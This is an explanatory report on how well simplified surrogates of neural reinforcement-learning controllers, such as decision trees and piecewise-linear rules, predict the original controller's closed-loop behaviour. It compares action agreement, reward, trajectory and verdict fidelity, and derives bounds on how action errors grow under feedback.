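# When a Simplified Surrogate of a Control Policy Predicts Its Behavior Under Feedback and Shift

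## What is a surrogate of a controller, and what should it predict?

A controller is a program or device that receives measurements from a system and sends back actions to steer it. Many controllers are now neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Such a network can work very well and still be impossible to read, because its behavior depends on thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. Researchers therefore fit a simpler controller, called the surrogate, to the network, which is called the original controller. A person can follow the surrogate line by line.

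The usual small example is a controller that keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart it is hinged to. In the standard test version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the controller receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns one point, and the run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or 500 steps have passed.

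Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a network on a close variant of this task, in which the push can take any strength from −3 to 3. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and roughly 67,000 weights. Their surrogate is a set of nested if-then rules, at most seven tests deep. Some tests use the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, a rough forecast of where the pole will be in a moment. A one-line surrogate of this kind would push right if the forecast is a lean to the right, and push left otherwise.

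The *state* is the information that, together with the push, determines what happens next. For the cart and pole, it is the four numbers. The *observation* is what the controller receives. In cart-pole, this is the full state, but a controller that received one photograph per step would get the angle without the speed. The *action* is the push. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and for most purposes it is the reinforcement learning term for a controller. The *plant* is the cart, the pole and the laws of motion that govern them. Plant and controller form a *closed loop* because the push changes the angle, and the new angle determines the next push. Imitation is therefore harder here than in tasks such as image classification, because a surrogate that pushes slightly differently from the network soon encounters different states.

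*Stability* is a property of the whole loop. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines a loop as stable if it returns to the goal in the long run from every starting state in some region around the goal. For example, a stable loop brings the pole back to upright after a nudge of two degrees. A loop that leaves the pole swaying forever is not stable in this sense, even if the pole never falls.

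### Forms that a person can read

The most common surrogate is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test compares a measurement with a threshold. The tree is readable because any one situation involves only one path. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how hard it is to work out a single action by hand from how hard it is to read the entire policy. A single action is easy to work out in a large tree, but the entire policy is hard to read.

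A surrogate's size therefore matters as much as its form. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) compares a tree with 100 leaves, which an engineer can inspect, with a forest of 190,628 nodes, which no one will inspect. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distills drone controllers into trees with about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. It treats the full tree as something to check automatically and suggests that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes.

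A tree with constant actions at its leaves needs many leaves to imitate a smooth response. Another kind of surrogate divides the state space into a few regions and uses a linear formula in each. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two rules were enough to match the original controller's score. With position x and velocity v, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 everywhere else. A reader can see at once that the first formula does not use velocity, but the slanted lines that separate the regions are harder to picture.

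Surrogates can also be short programs. Kohler and colleagues give one for a version of Mountain Car with three actions. It computes a weighted sum of position and velocity for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. The sum for pushing left has a weight of −30.83 on velocity, so leftward motion strongly favors a push to the left. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a program for scheduling jobs picks a particular heuristic whenever a weighted sum of five features is positive, so the sign of each weight shows whether a higher value of that feature favors or disfavors the heuristic.

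Control engineers have a much older kind of surrogate, the low-order linear controller. A linear controller may store internal variables, such as a running average of the pole's angle, and its *order* is the number of these variables. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds* that a low order is preferable because it makes a controller easier to maintain and interpret and reduces the computation needed to run it. Such a controller is readable to an engineer because a few numbers determine its response to any input and the consequences can be calculated exactly, with no if-then rules to trace.

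All of these are approximations, but exact conversion is also possible. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes how to turn a network into a tree with soft, graded tests that computes the same function. After conversion, formal checking ran 21 times faster on Mountain Car and twice as fast on cart-pole. Whatever holds for such a tree also holds for the network, whereas applying a finding about an approximate surrogate to the network requires an argument.

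### Replacing a controller and predicting it

A surrogate can either replace the original controller or predict its behavior. In the first case, the engineer switches the network off and runs the tree instead. The engineer can then test the tree directly, and what the network would have done no longer matters. In the second case, the network keeps running, and people read the tree to learn what the network will do. Prediction is the harder case and the main subject here. It is also one of the field's stated goals. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026), for instance, defines interpretability as a person's ability to understand, explain and predict a policy's behavior.

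A surrogate used for prediction should be judged by how closely it matches the original controller's behavior, not by how well it controls. If the original drops the pole, a faithful surrogate drops it too. Kohler and colleagues found that simpler policies sometimes earn more reward than more complex ones. A surrogate that earns more reward than the original may be a good replacement for it, but it mispredicts the original's reward.

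Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example in which an excellent replacement for a policy is useless for predicting its actions. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and, one step before the end, drops through an exit for a reward of T, the length of the run. Another policy walks right to the far end and collects T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. For large T the rewards are nearly equal, so the right-walking policy is an excellent replacement. But it predicts the best policy's actions very badly, since it takes the opposite action at every step but the last.

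The example was meant to support their extraction method, VIPER, which weights each training state by how much reward the worst action there would lose. By that measure, the right-walker beats a policy that copies the best one everywhere except at the exit, where it walks past and earns nothing. This is the correct choice for someone who wants a replacement for the original policy. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods optimize for reward although their stated purpose is to explain the original, and that the extracted rules therefore often fail to account for what the original did. The objection seems right to the extent that people read the rules as an explanation, but it doesn't apply to using the tree as a controller.

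*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) states the general difficulty: "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy." Farooq and Iqbal addressed this by checking 18 properties on their distilled trees, then running the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether key results carried over. They needed the extra runs because 97.9% agreement on actions gave them no useful worst-case guarantee. The probability of a collision was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, and the probability of capturing all three targets in time was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks.

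A surrogate does not have to be readable to predict behavior. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to the training log of a driving, parking or walking agent, covering both the agent's actions and the plant's responses. Given a new parking layout, the model generates imagined episodes and returns a score for how likely the agent is to fail. Engineers then run the simulator only on the layouts with high scores. The model is unreadable and is used only for prediction, not to control the car. Because it includes the plant's responses, it can generate trajectories on its own, whereas a readable tree that imitates only the controller must first be connected to a plant or a model of one.

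### Four standards of fidelity

Four standards are in use for judging whether a surrogate's predictions are right. In order of increasing consequence, they are whether the surrogate takes the same actions as the controller on given states, earns the same score, follows the same trajectory, or gets the same verdict on a property such as stability or safety.

Matching actions is the easiest to measure, because both controllers' actions can be compared on a fixed set of states without running the surrogate in the loop. *ReShap* (2026) reports fidelity as the share of matching actions. For continuous actions, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared difference, but they note that a lower action error does not necessarily bring a higher score. Agreement on actions therefore does not by itself establish how the surrogate will behave in the loop.

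Comparing scores requires running both loops. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues divide the surrogate's total reward by the original's, and the result should be close to 1. This checks the closed loop only coarsely, because a score reduces a whole run to one number. In Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing experiment, the network earned the full 1,000 points in every evaluation run, and the tree did so in all 50 of its runs. Under the network, the pole stayed nearly vertical and the cart hardly moved. Under the tree, which can only output a limited set of fixed forces, the pole swung back and forth between two angles while the force rapidly changed direction. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this kind of switching could cause severe wear on real hardware. The reward counts only steps survived, so the score ratio was perfect even though the tree would have been a very poor predictor of the network's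 demands on a motor.

The standard with the most at stake is whether the surrogate and the original controller get the same verdict, pass or fail. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a simplified game of Pong, with one paddle and a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. The network earned the maximum of 250 points over 50 games, and the tree also played perfectly. They then used an automatic solver to look for any starting position from which the tree loses. The solver found that when the ball starts close to a side wall, the tree makes the paddle jitter back and forth, and the ball can get past. The network does not have this flaw, although they could not rule out others. Someone who judged the network by the tree would have wrongly attributed this failure to the network. The reverse error, where the surrogate passes and the original fails, is more dangerous,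 and matching scores do not exclude it.

These standards are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. Two loops can get the same verdict while following different trajectories. Bastani and colleagues examined a cart-pole network and its tree, both with perfect scores, and found that neither was stable, so the tree was a correct guide to the network's stability. Close trajectories do constrain verdicts, but they don't guarantee the same one. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) shows that if two trajectories are close, in a distance that tolerates small shifts in timing, then they satisfy close versions of the same logical requirements. If the pole's maximum tilt is 11.9 degrees under the original and 12.1 under the surrogate, the trajectories can be close even though only the original meets a 12-degree limit. A verdict such as "never falls" also covers every permitted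 starting state, which no finite set of matching runs can do.

### The loop in equations

Two equations describe the loop:

y = Gu + v

u = Ky + e

Here y is the measurement, u the action, G the plant and K the controller. The disturbance v acts on the measurement, like sensor noise, and e acts on the action, like an extra shove to the cart. Inserting the controller's equation into the plant's gives (I − GK)y = Ge + v, where I is the identity, which passes a signal through unchanged. Hence

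y = (I − GK)⁻¹(Ge + v).

Many textbooks write u = −Ky instead, so their formulas contain I + GK. This report uses u = Ky, as Ren and colleagues do, so the corrective minus sign is part of K.

A crude model of the pole illustrates the convention. Near upright, the lean y changes at a rate equal to itself plus the push u, so dy/dt = y + u. Without a push, the pole falls. With K = −3, the loop becomes dy/dt = −2y + e, which is stable because any lean decays.

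Linear systems like this one respond to a steady oscillation with an oscillation of the same frequency, made larger or smaller and shifted in time. The *transfer function* gives the change in size and timing at each frequency. The plant's transfer function is G(s) = 1/(s − 1), where s stands for differentiation in time. The closed loop's transfer function from the shove e to the lean y is 1/(s + 2). The *peak gain*, or H-infinity norm, of a stable system is its largest amplification over all frequencies. For a car on a washboard road, it is the ratio of the car's shaking to the height of the bumps at the speed that shakes the car most. A constant shove of size 1 tilts the pole by 1/2, and alternating shoves of the same size tilt it less, so the peak gain is 1/2.

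Now let the surrogate be K̂ = −2. Its loop is dy/dt = −y + e, which is also stable, with a peak gain of 1. The *residual* is the difference between the two controllers' actions on the same input, Ky − K̂y, which is −1/2 at a lean of 1/2. Closed-loop fidelity instead compares the leans that the two loops produce, each running under its own controller. Under the constant shove, the original settles at a lean of 1/2 and the surrogate at 1. If a run ends only when the lean reaches 2, neither run ends, and both controllers earn the same score.

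When K is a neural network, Ky means the network's output for the input y. The two loop equations still hold, but the transfer functions and the formula with the inverse are exact only for a linear approximation, which for a pole holds only close to upright.

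## Does close agreement on actions mean the same behavior?

Several recent studies measured both how closely a surrogate's actions match the original policy's on a fixed set of states and how similarly the two behave in the loop. A close match in actions often did not mean similar behavior.

### The measures and the states behind them

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write the share of matching actions as

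F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

Here π is the original controller, π̂ is the surrogate, and the sum runs over the states s in a set S. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. *ReShap*, a follow-up with the same first author, uses the same formula. The mean squared action error, used for continuous actions, is the average of (π(s) − π̂(s))² over S. If the original pushes with a force of 1.0 in some state and the surrogate with 0.9, the squared error for that state is 0.01.

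Both measures are averages over S, and neither formula specifies which states S contains. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted matches at every point on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities in Mountain Car. A grid gives states the car never reaches the same weight as states it passes through on every run. It also becomes too large with more than a few measurements, so in those cases they use a validation set instead. Dmitruka and Freivalds used only stressed states of a power grid, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows how S was chosen.

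Dahlin and colleagues also ran both controllers from 400 starting states and compared their total rewards from each state. As the depth of ordinary decision trees increased from 2 to 9, agreement on the grid rose steadily, but the difference in rewards hardly changed and, if anything, grew slightly. The deepest trees matched or slightly beat the network's average reward, so the extra agreement made them better replacements for the network, though not better at predicting what it would earn from a given start.

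Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. In two of the *ReShap* experiments, on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, one of the trained networks took the same action in every recorded state. The tree fitted to the Ms. Pac-Man network is a single leaf that outputs action 8, and it agrees with the network on all 173,506 states. Agreement of 90% is therefore impressive only if always guessing the most common action would do much worse.

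### Two surrogates of the same network

SILVER, a 2025 method for tasks with two actions, builds its surrogate from Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. SILVER groups states with similar Shapley values, looks for states on the border between two groups, and fits a simple formula to them. Qian and Zhao extended it to more actions by running the network on each border state to see which action it output. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so they fitted each surrogate to 36 border states.

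One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network 82.9% of the time and played badly, while a tree for RoadRunner agreed only 54.7% of the time and outscored its network. These cases come from different games and networks, so they show only that the agreement percentage that goes with good play in one setting can't be used to judge play in another.

In a cleaner comparison, *ReShap* drops the border states and fits surrogates to everything the network did in 1,000 episodes. For one network trained on Lunar Lander, where a craft must land softly between two flags, a decision tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return (total reward). A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the largest sum, agreed on 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. *ReShap* concludes that return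 should be the main measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic.

That conclusion suits someone who wants to replace the network. For prediction, the tree is better here, and it also had the higher agreement. But neither surrogate predicted the network's return well, because the tree understated it by 54 percentage points and the regression overstated it by 98.

The same experiments show how a poor measure of error can ruin a surrogate. *ReShap* also fitted a linear regression to the action numbers. In Lunar Lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A prediction midway between left and right is therefore near 2, which fires the main engine. Squared error counts this as a small mistake because 2 is close to both 1 and 3, but the numbers are only labels. The surrogate crashed the lander, with returns between −258% and −1,471% of the networks' returns.

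### Nine control tasks with continuous actions

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID, which uses slanted boundaries and linear formulas, for tasks in which the action is a number. To choose a split in its tree, the algorithm tries random boundaries through recorded states and keeps the one that lets linear formulas fit best on its two sides. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the boundary. The algorithm then drops measurements that contribute little and merges neighboring regions wherever one formula fits almost as well as two.

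The training states come from the original network's runs, with random noise added so that the surrogate also learns what the network does slightly off its usual path. ORCAID also retrains the surrogate on states from the surrogate's runs where the two controllers differ strongly.

The nine test tasks range from Mountain Car to Half Cheetah, a simulated runner with 17 measurements and six motors. For each task, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three networks and fitted three surrogates to each, so every result is an average of nine runs. They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees, whose leaves hold constants, and with two rule-based methods. Cubist produces rules that test single measurements and end in linear formulas. RuleFit adds rules as extra terms in a single linear formula. The team measured a surrogate's size as roughly the count of numbers and conditions that a reader would have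 to take in.

On Mountain Car, ORCAID earned 98% of the network's reward with a size of 24, while an ordinary tree needed a size of 185 to reach 99%. On Inverted Double Pendulum, in which a cart balances two poles hinged end to end, ORCAID matched the network's reward with a size of 146. Cubist earned at most 69%, even with sizes above 1,000, and ordinary trees earned about 5%. ORCAID worked less well on Half Cheetah, where it needed a size of about 3,200 to earn 84% of the reward, and few people would call a model that large readable.

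Within a single method, lower action error usually went with higher reward. As ORCAID's trees for Mountain Car deepened from one level to three, the error fell from 0.056 to 0.017 and the reward rose from 55% to 98%. But there were large exceptions, especially between methods:

| Task | Surrogate | Mean squared action error | Reward relative to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | Cubist, 1 rule | 0.017 | 101% |
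| Inverted Pendulum | Cubist, 2 rules | 0.012 | 63% |
| Inverted Pendulum | Ordinary tree, depth 4 | 0.010 | 46% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | ORCAID, depth 3 | 0.012 | 103% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Cubist, 100 rules | 0.012 | 51% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | RuleFit, 14 rules | 0.079 | 87% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Ordinary tree, depth 20 | 0.056 | 18% |

Each average covers only nine runs, and the 63% for Cubist is uncertain by about nine points, but that is far too little to explain these gaps. On Hopper, the surrogate with the larger error earned almost five times as much reward.

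Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute the mismatch to small deviations that compound over time and lead to different trajectories. How the error varies with the state probably matters too. In the earlier pole model, dy/dt = y + u, the original controller is u = −3y. One possible surrogate is a tree with a leaf that outputs no push for any lean between −0.1 and 0.1. Another is the formula u = −3y + 0.18, which always pushes a little too far to one side. Over those leans, weighted equally, the tree's mean squared error is 0.030 and the formula's is 0.032.

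Inside the leaf, the tree's loop is dy/dt = y, so any lean grows until it reaches the edge of the leaf. The formula's loop is dy/dt = −2y + 0.18, which settles at a lean of 0.09. The formula has the larger error but keeps the pole up, because its push still changes with the lean in the same way as the original's. A tree with constant leaves loses that response wherever a leaf is wide. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree also tracked the network's forces closely on recorded states, but it switched rapidly in the loop.

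ORCAID's results offer some support for this explanation. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replaced the linear formulas in its leaves with constants, its reward on the Pendulum task fell from 88% to 65% at the same depth. This evidence is weak because the change probably also raised the action error.

### Surrogates that outlast the original

Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a network to run a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. The network chooses among 219 ways of switching equipment between connections to redirect current away from overloaded lines. They distilled the network into the 100-leaf tree and the much larger forest described earlier. On stressed states, the tree chose the network's most probable action 78.3% of the time and the forest 63.3%. Almost all of the tree's other choices were among the network's top three.

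They then ran all the controllers through 100 new episodes, each lasting at most three simulated weeks:

| Controller | Agreement with the network | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Episodes lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |
| No intervention | – | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |

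A 15-point difference in agreement had almost no effect on the outcome. The tree and the forest behaved far more like each other than like the network they imitate. Both are better controllers than the network but misleading guides to its behavior. A forecast based on the tree would have put the network's three-week survival rate at 59%, when the true rate was 37%.

Part of the explanation may be that the network draws each action at random from a set of probabilities. At the end of training, it was still about as random as an even choice among four actions. The tree and the forest always give the same answer to the same input, and Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this helps them avoid some of the bad actions the network draws. If so, the agreement figure compares the surrogates with the wrong controller, because it measures how often they match the network's most probable action, while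 the network in the loop often takes a different one.

The tree also misrepresents which measurements the network relies on. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled the measurements one at a time and observed how much each controller's choices changed. The network depended most on the load on one power line, while the tree and the forest depended most on which connection one piece of equipment was using. Such tests are less reliable when measurements are correlated, as they are in a power grid. Still, an operator who read the tree would conclude that the network responds mainly to how the grid is wired, when it seems to respond mainly to how heavily the lines are loaded. A controller that relies on wiring and one that relies on load can choose the same actions in the recorded states, but different actions when the same wiring occurs with different loads.

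### Weighting a disagreement by its cost

All these measures weight disagreements equally or by size. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used the corridor described earlier to show how misleading this can be.

In a run of T = 300 steps with α = 0.5, the left-walker misses only the exit. It agrees with the best policy on more than 99% of steps but earns 0 points instead of 300. The right-walker disagrees on a large share of its steps and earns T − α = 299.5. Counting disagreements, which theorists call the 0-1 loss, therefore ranks the worse policy higher. The disagreements are already counted on the states that each policy itself visits, so a better choice of states would not solve the problem.

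Their remedy is to ask what each action costs. Let V(s) be the total reward still to come if the original stays in control from state s onward. Let Q(s, a) be the total if the controller takes action a once and the original takes over afterwards. The loss of a surrogate in state s is then

ℓ(s, π̂) = V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)).

The sum of these losses over the surrogate's own run is exactly the original's expected reward minus the surrogate's. The left-walker's average loss per step is 300/300 = 1, and the right-walker's is 0.5/300, or about 0.002. Ranking the two by loss now gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

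VIPER weights each state by V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is how much return is lost by taking the worst action there. It draws training states in proportion to these weights and fits an ordinary decision tree to them. The weight is large where one wrong push drops the pole and close to zero where every action leads to much the same result.

The gain appears in the guarantees. For training that counts all disagreements equally, the bound on the reward the surrogate can lose is roughly uTε, where u is the most reward a single wrong action can lose, T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the rate of disagreement in training. In cart-pole, one wrong push can lose the reward for the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T. With T = 500 and a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound is 500 × 500 × 0.01 = 2,500 points, five times the maximum score. The bound is lower than the maximum score only if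 the disagreement rate is below 0.2%.

With weighting, the bound on lost performance is roughly Tε′, where ε′ is the weighted training loss, which accounts for how much harm each mistake does. This training loss stays small if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states, however often it disagrees with the policy elsewhere. The bound then grows in proportion to T, whereas the unweighted bound can grow with T².

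Neither guarantee covers decision trees, because the proofs require a kind of loss function that trees do not have. VIPER applies the same procedure heuristically and keeps the best tree it finds. Its trees were about a tenth the size of those from unweighted training.

These bounds are also inadequate for prediction because they limit how far the surrogate's reward can fall below the original's, but not how far it can rise above it. The power-grid tree would satisfy any such bound, yet it was wrong about the network in 22 of 100 episodes.

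### Evidence from 40,000 surrogates

Kohler and colleagues provide the broadest test of training methods. They distilled existing networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies: linear formulas, ordinary and oblique decision trees, and very small networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. They scored each policy by its reward over 100 episodes and did not report agreement on actions.

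Behavior cloning, the simplest training method, fits the surrogate to the original's actions on states that the original visited, so in effect it maximizes agreement on those states. On classic control and the simulated robots, it did clearly worse than a method that also collects states from the surrogate's own runs. On Atari, training with the VIPER weights gave the best results. Both findings suggest that agreement on the original's states is a poor target even for someone who cares only about reward.

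The surrogate policies almost always matched the original networks on classic control, but on the robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best training method. Small networks tended to be the best surrogates on classic control, and trees on Atari. Success on cart-pole is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of surrogate will work on a harder task.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, dropped imitation altogether. Their method takes a complete description of a task with finitely many states and searches for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. Given enough time, it can also prove that no better tree of that size exists. Trees with only seven tests came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 tasks.

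Vos and Verwer argue that a small tree that imitates a complex policy wastes its few tests on states that the tree itself never reaches. Their method instead searches for a tree without imitating a policy. This is an improvement for someone who wants a readable controller, though the search becomes very slow for large tasks. The method doesn't help someone who wants to predict an existing network, because it doesn't use the network.

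### What agreement does establish

Agreement is a good measure of how well the surrogate predicts the original's next action in states like those in S. On stressed states of the power grid, the tree picks the network's top-ranked action about four times out of five. An operator can use the tree to predict what the network is likely to recommend now, provided that the current state resembles the test states.

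If a surrogate matches the original controller exactly on every state along one of the original's runs, it predicts that whole run correctly, provided that the plant and both controllers contain no randomness. Both loops start in the same state, take the same action, reach the same next state, and so on to the end. This reasoning holds only until the first disagreement, after which the surrogate may be in states that nobody tested. At 99% agreement, a run of 500 steps contains five disagreements on average.

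A rough surrogate can also suggest where to test the original. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their surrogates and mirrored the conditions, so that a rule for a swimmer bent one way applied to a swimmer bent the other way. They let the network run as usual but overrode it with the rule's action whenever the mirrored condition held. If the reward rose, the network had been making poor decisions in those states. On Lunar Lander, the best override raised the network's reward by 8.2%. On Hopper, surrogates with a single split often exposed a weakness, although they earned only 72% of the network's reward on their own. These findings do not depend on how well the surrogate matches the network, because the network itself was running in the loop.

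## How does a small action error grow once it is fed back?

Suppose the state of a plant is a single number x, which follows the rule x' = 1.2x + u, where x' is the state one step later. With no control, x moves 20% further from zero at every step. The original controller is u = −0.70x, so its loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.70 = 0.50 per step. The surrogate is u = −0.65x, with a loop factor of 0.55. Both loops start at x = 1:

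| Step | State under the original | State under the surrogate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks at step 2 and then shrinks toward zero. At every step, the surrogate adds a new error of 0.05 times its current state, while the original's loop factor halves the existing gap. The gap at step 2 is 0.0525, the sum of half the step 1 gap (0.025) and the new error (0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275).

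### The gap, step by step

The same bookkeeping works for any plant. Let f(x, u) be the next state, π the original controller and π̂ the surrogate. The original's loop visits the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the surrogate's loop visits x̂₀, x̂₁, x̂₂, from the same start. To compare the two next states, imagine that the original takes over for one step in the surrogate's current state. Adding and subtracting the result gives

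x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁ = [f(x̂ₜ, π̂(x̂ₜ)) − f(x̂ₜ, π(x̂ₜ))] + [f(x̂ₜ, π(x̂ₜ)) − f(xₜ, π(xₜ))].

In the first bracket the state is the same and the actions differ. If the two actions differ by at most δ, and the plant amplifies a difference in action by at most L, this bracket is at most Lδ. In the second bracket the controller is the same and the states differ. If the original's loop *contracts* at rate r, meaning that one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most r < 1, the second bracket is at most r times the current gap. So the gap dₜ obeys

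dₜ₊₁ ≤ r dₜ + Lδ.

Starting from zero, the gap is at most Lδ after one step, Lδ(1 + r) after two and Lδ(1 + r + r²) after three. The sum in brackets never reaches 1/(1 − r), so at every step

dₜ < Lδ/(1 − r).

This is the original-loop bound. In the example, L = 1, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, so the bound is 0.1, about twice the largest gap in the table. It is loose here because the surrogate's error shrinks with the state, while the bound is calculated as if the error stayed at its maximum.

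In this bound, δ is the action error on the states that the *surrogate* visits. If the surrogate drifts to states where it is inaccurate, δ grows, and so does the bound. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, make this point about imitation in general. A stable original does not prevent runaway errors, because a surrogate that destabilizes the plant makes the action errors in the bound grow exponentially.

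One way to limit this growth is to check the surrogate's action error throughout a tube around the original policy's path. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a lemma from earlier work that gives the accuracy needed. If the action error is at most (1 − r)d/L everywhere within distance d of the original's path, the surrogate's path never leaves the tube. The proof goes step by step, showing that while the surrogate is inside the tube, its error is small enough to keep the next state inside too. In the example, a tube of radius 0.12 meets the condition, since the error at the largest state in the tube, 1.12, is 0.056 and the lemma allows 0.06.

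### A bound that needs only the original's runs

The derivation also works with the roles exchanged. This time, imagine that the surrogate takes over for one step in the *original's* current state:

x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁ = [f(x̂ₜ, π̂(x̂ₜ)) − f(xₜ, π̂(xₜ))] + [f(xₜ, π̂(xₜ)) − f(xₜ, π(xₜ))].

If the surrogate's loop contracts at rate r̂, the first bracket is at most r̂ times the current gap. The second is at most Lδ*, where δ* is the largest action error on the states that the original visits. Hence

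dₜ < Lδ*/(1 − r̂).

In the example, this surrogate-loop bound is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, which is barely different from 0.1, but it is far more convenient for prediction. Whoever operates the original controller usually has a log of its states and actions, and can find δ* by running the logged states through the surrogate and comparing the actions, without putting the surrogate in control. The surrogate-loop bound also uses the contraction rate of the readable surrogate's loop, which takes one subtraction to find in the scalar example, whereas the original-loop bound requires the contraction rate of a neural network's loop, which is much harder to find.

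The surrogate-loop bound also doesn't assume that the original works well. If the original were about to lose control, a surrogate with a contracting loop would act differently in those states, and the difference would appear in δ*. If δ* stays small over a whole run, the original must have stayed close to the surrogate's path on that run. But a log only provides δ* for the runs it contains, and the error may be larger from a new starting state.

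Calculating r̂ and L requires a model of the plant, because both depend on the plant and the surrogate together. Given both, the argument extends from trajectories to costs. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the surrogate's loop is stable and its actions vary gradually with the state, its expected cost exceeds the original's by at most the total action error on the original's states times a constant that does not depend on the length of the run.

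### What slow contraction does

The factor 1/(1 − r) determines how much an action error can grow. Suppose the surrogate differs from the original controller only by a constant error of 0.05, so that it is u = −0.70x + 0.05. With r = 0.5, the factor is 2 and the gap settles at 0.1. If the original is instead the weaker controller u = −0.22x, with r = 0.98, and its surrogate has the same constant error, the factor is 50 and the gap climbs toward 2.5. The bound is tight for a constant error because the gap converges to it.

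The error grows slowly. With r = 0.98, the gap is 0.46 after 10 steps and 2.17 after 100, so a ten-step comparison would show less than a fifth of the value the gap eventually approaches.

An error in the coefficient can be worse than a constant error. If the surrogate of u = −0.22x is u = −0.17x, its loop factor is 1.03, and the state grows. On the original's own states, which start at 1 and shrink, the action error never exceeds 0.05, as in the table. But after 100 steps, the state is 0.13 under the original and 19 under the surrogate. The surrogate-loop bound does not apply here because it requires a contracting surrogate loop, which means a factor below 1.

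In real feedback loops, errors rarely grow or shrink at a single rate. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) studied how errors spread in twelve simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or hanging up a tool. Goyal altered one action slightly and compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one over the next 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the fitted rate implied that the gap between the runs at least halved in that time, and as unstable if it implied that the gap at least doubled. When the policy could react at every step, only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable, while hundreds were not.

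Many of the other states fell in between, where the loop may still contract. A loop with r = 0.98 contracts, but it would count as unresolved because it shrinks a gap by only 38% in 24 steps. Such a loop also multiplies a constant error by 50, so the finding is not very reassuring. The policies had learned from demonstrations, mostly without practice in recovering from mistakes, and networks trained by reinforcement learning may do better.

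The measured rate also depended on how many steps Goyal measured. Goyal replayed the remaining actions blindly from recorded states of a lifting task. The gap grew quickly and then leveled off, so 70% of states were unstable over 8 steps but only 21% over 24. A single r for a whole task is therefore an idealization. If r is used as a guarantee, it has to cover the worst states the loop visits, and it may then be much closer to 1 than the typical rate.

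### When an action is either right or wrong

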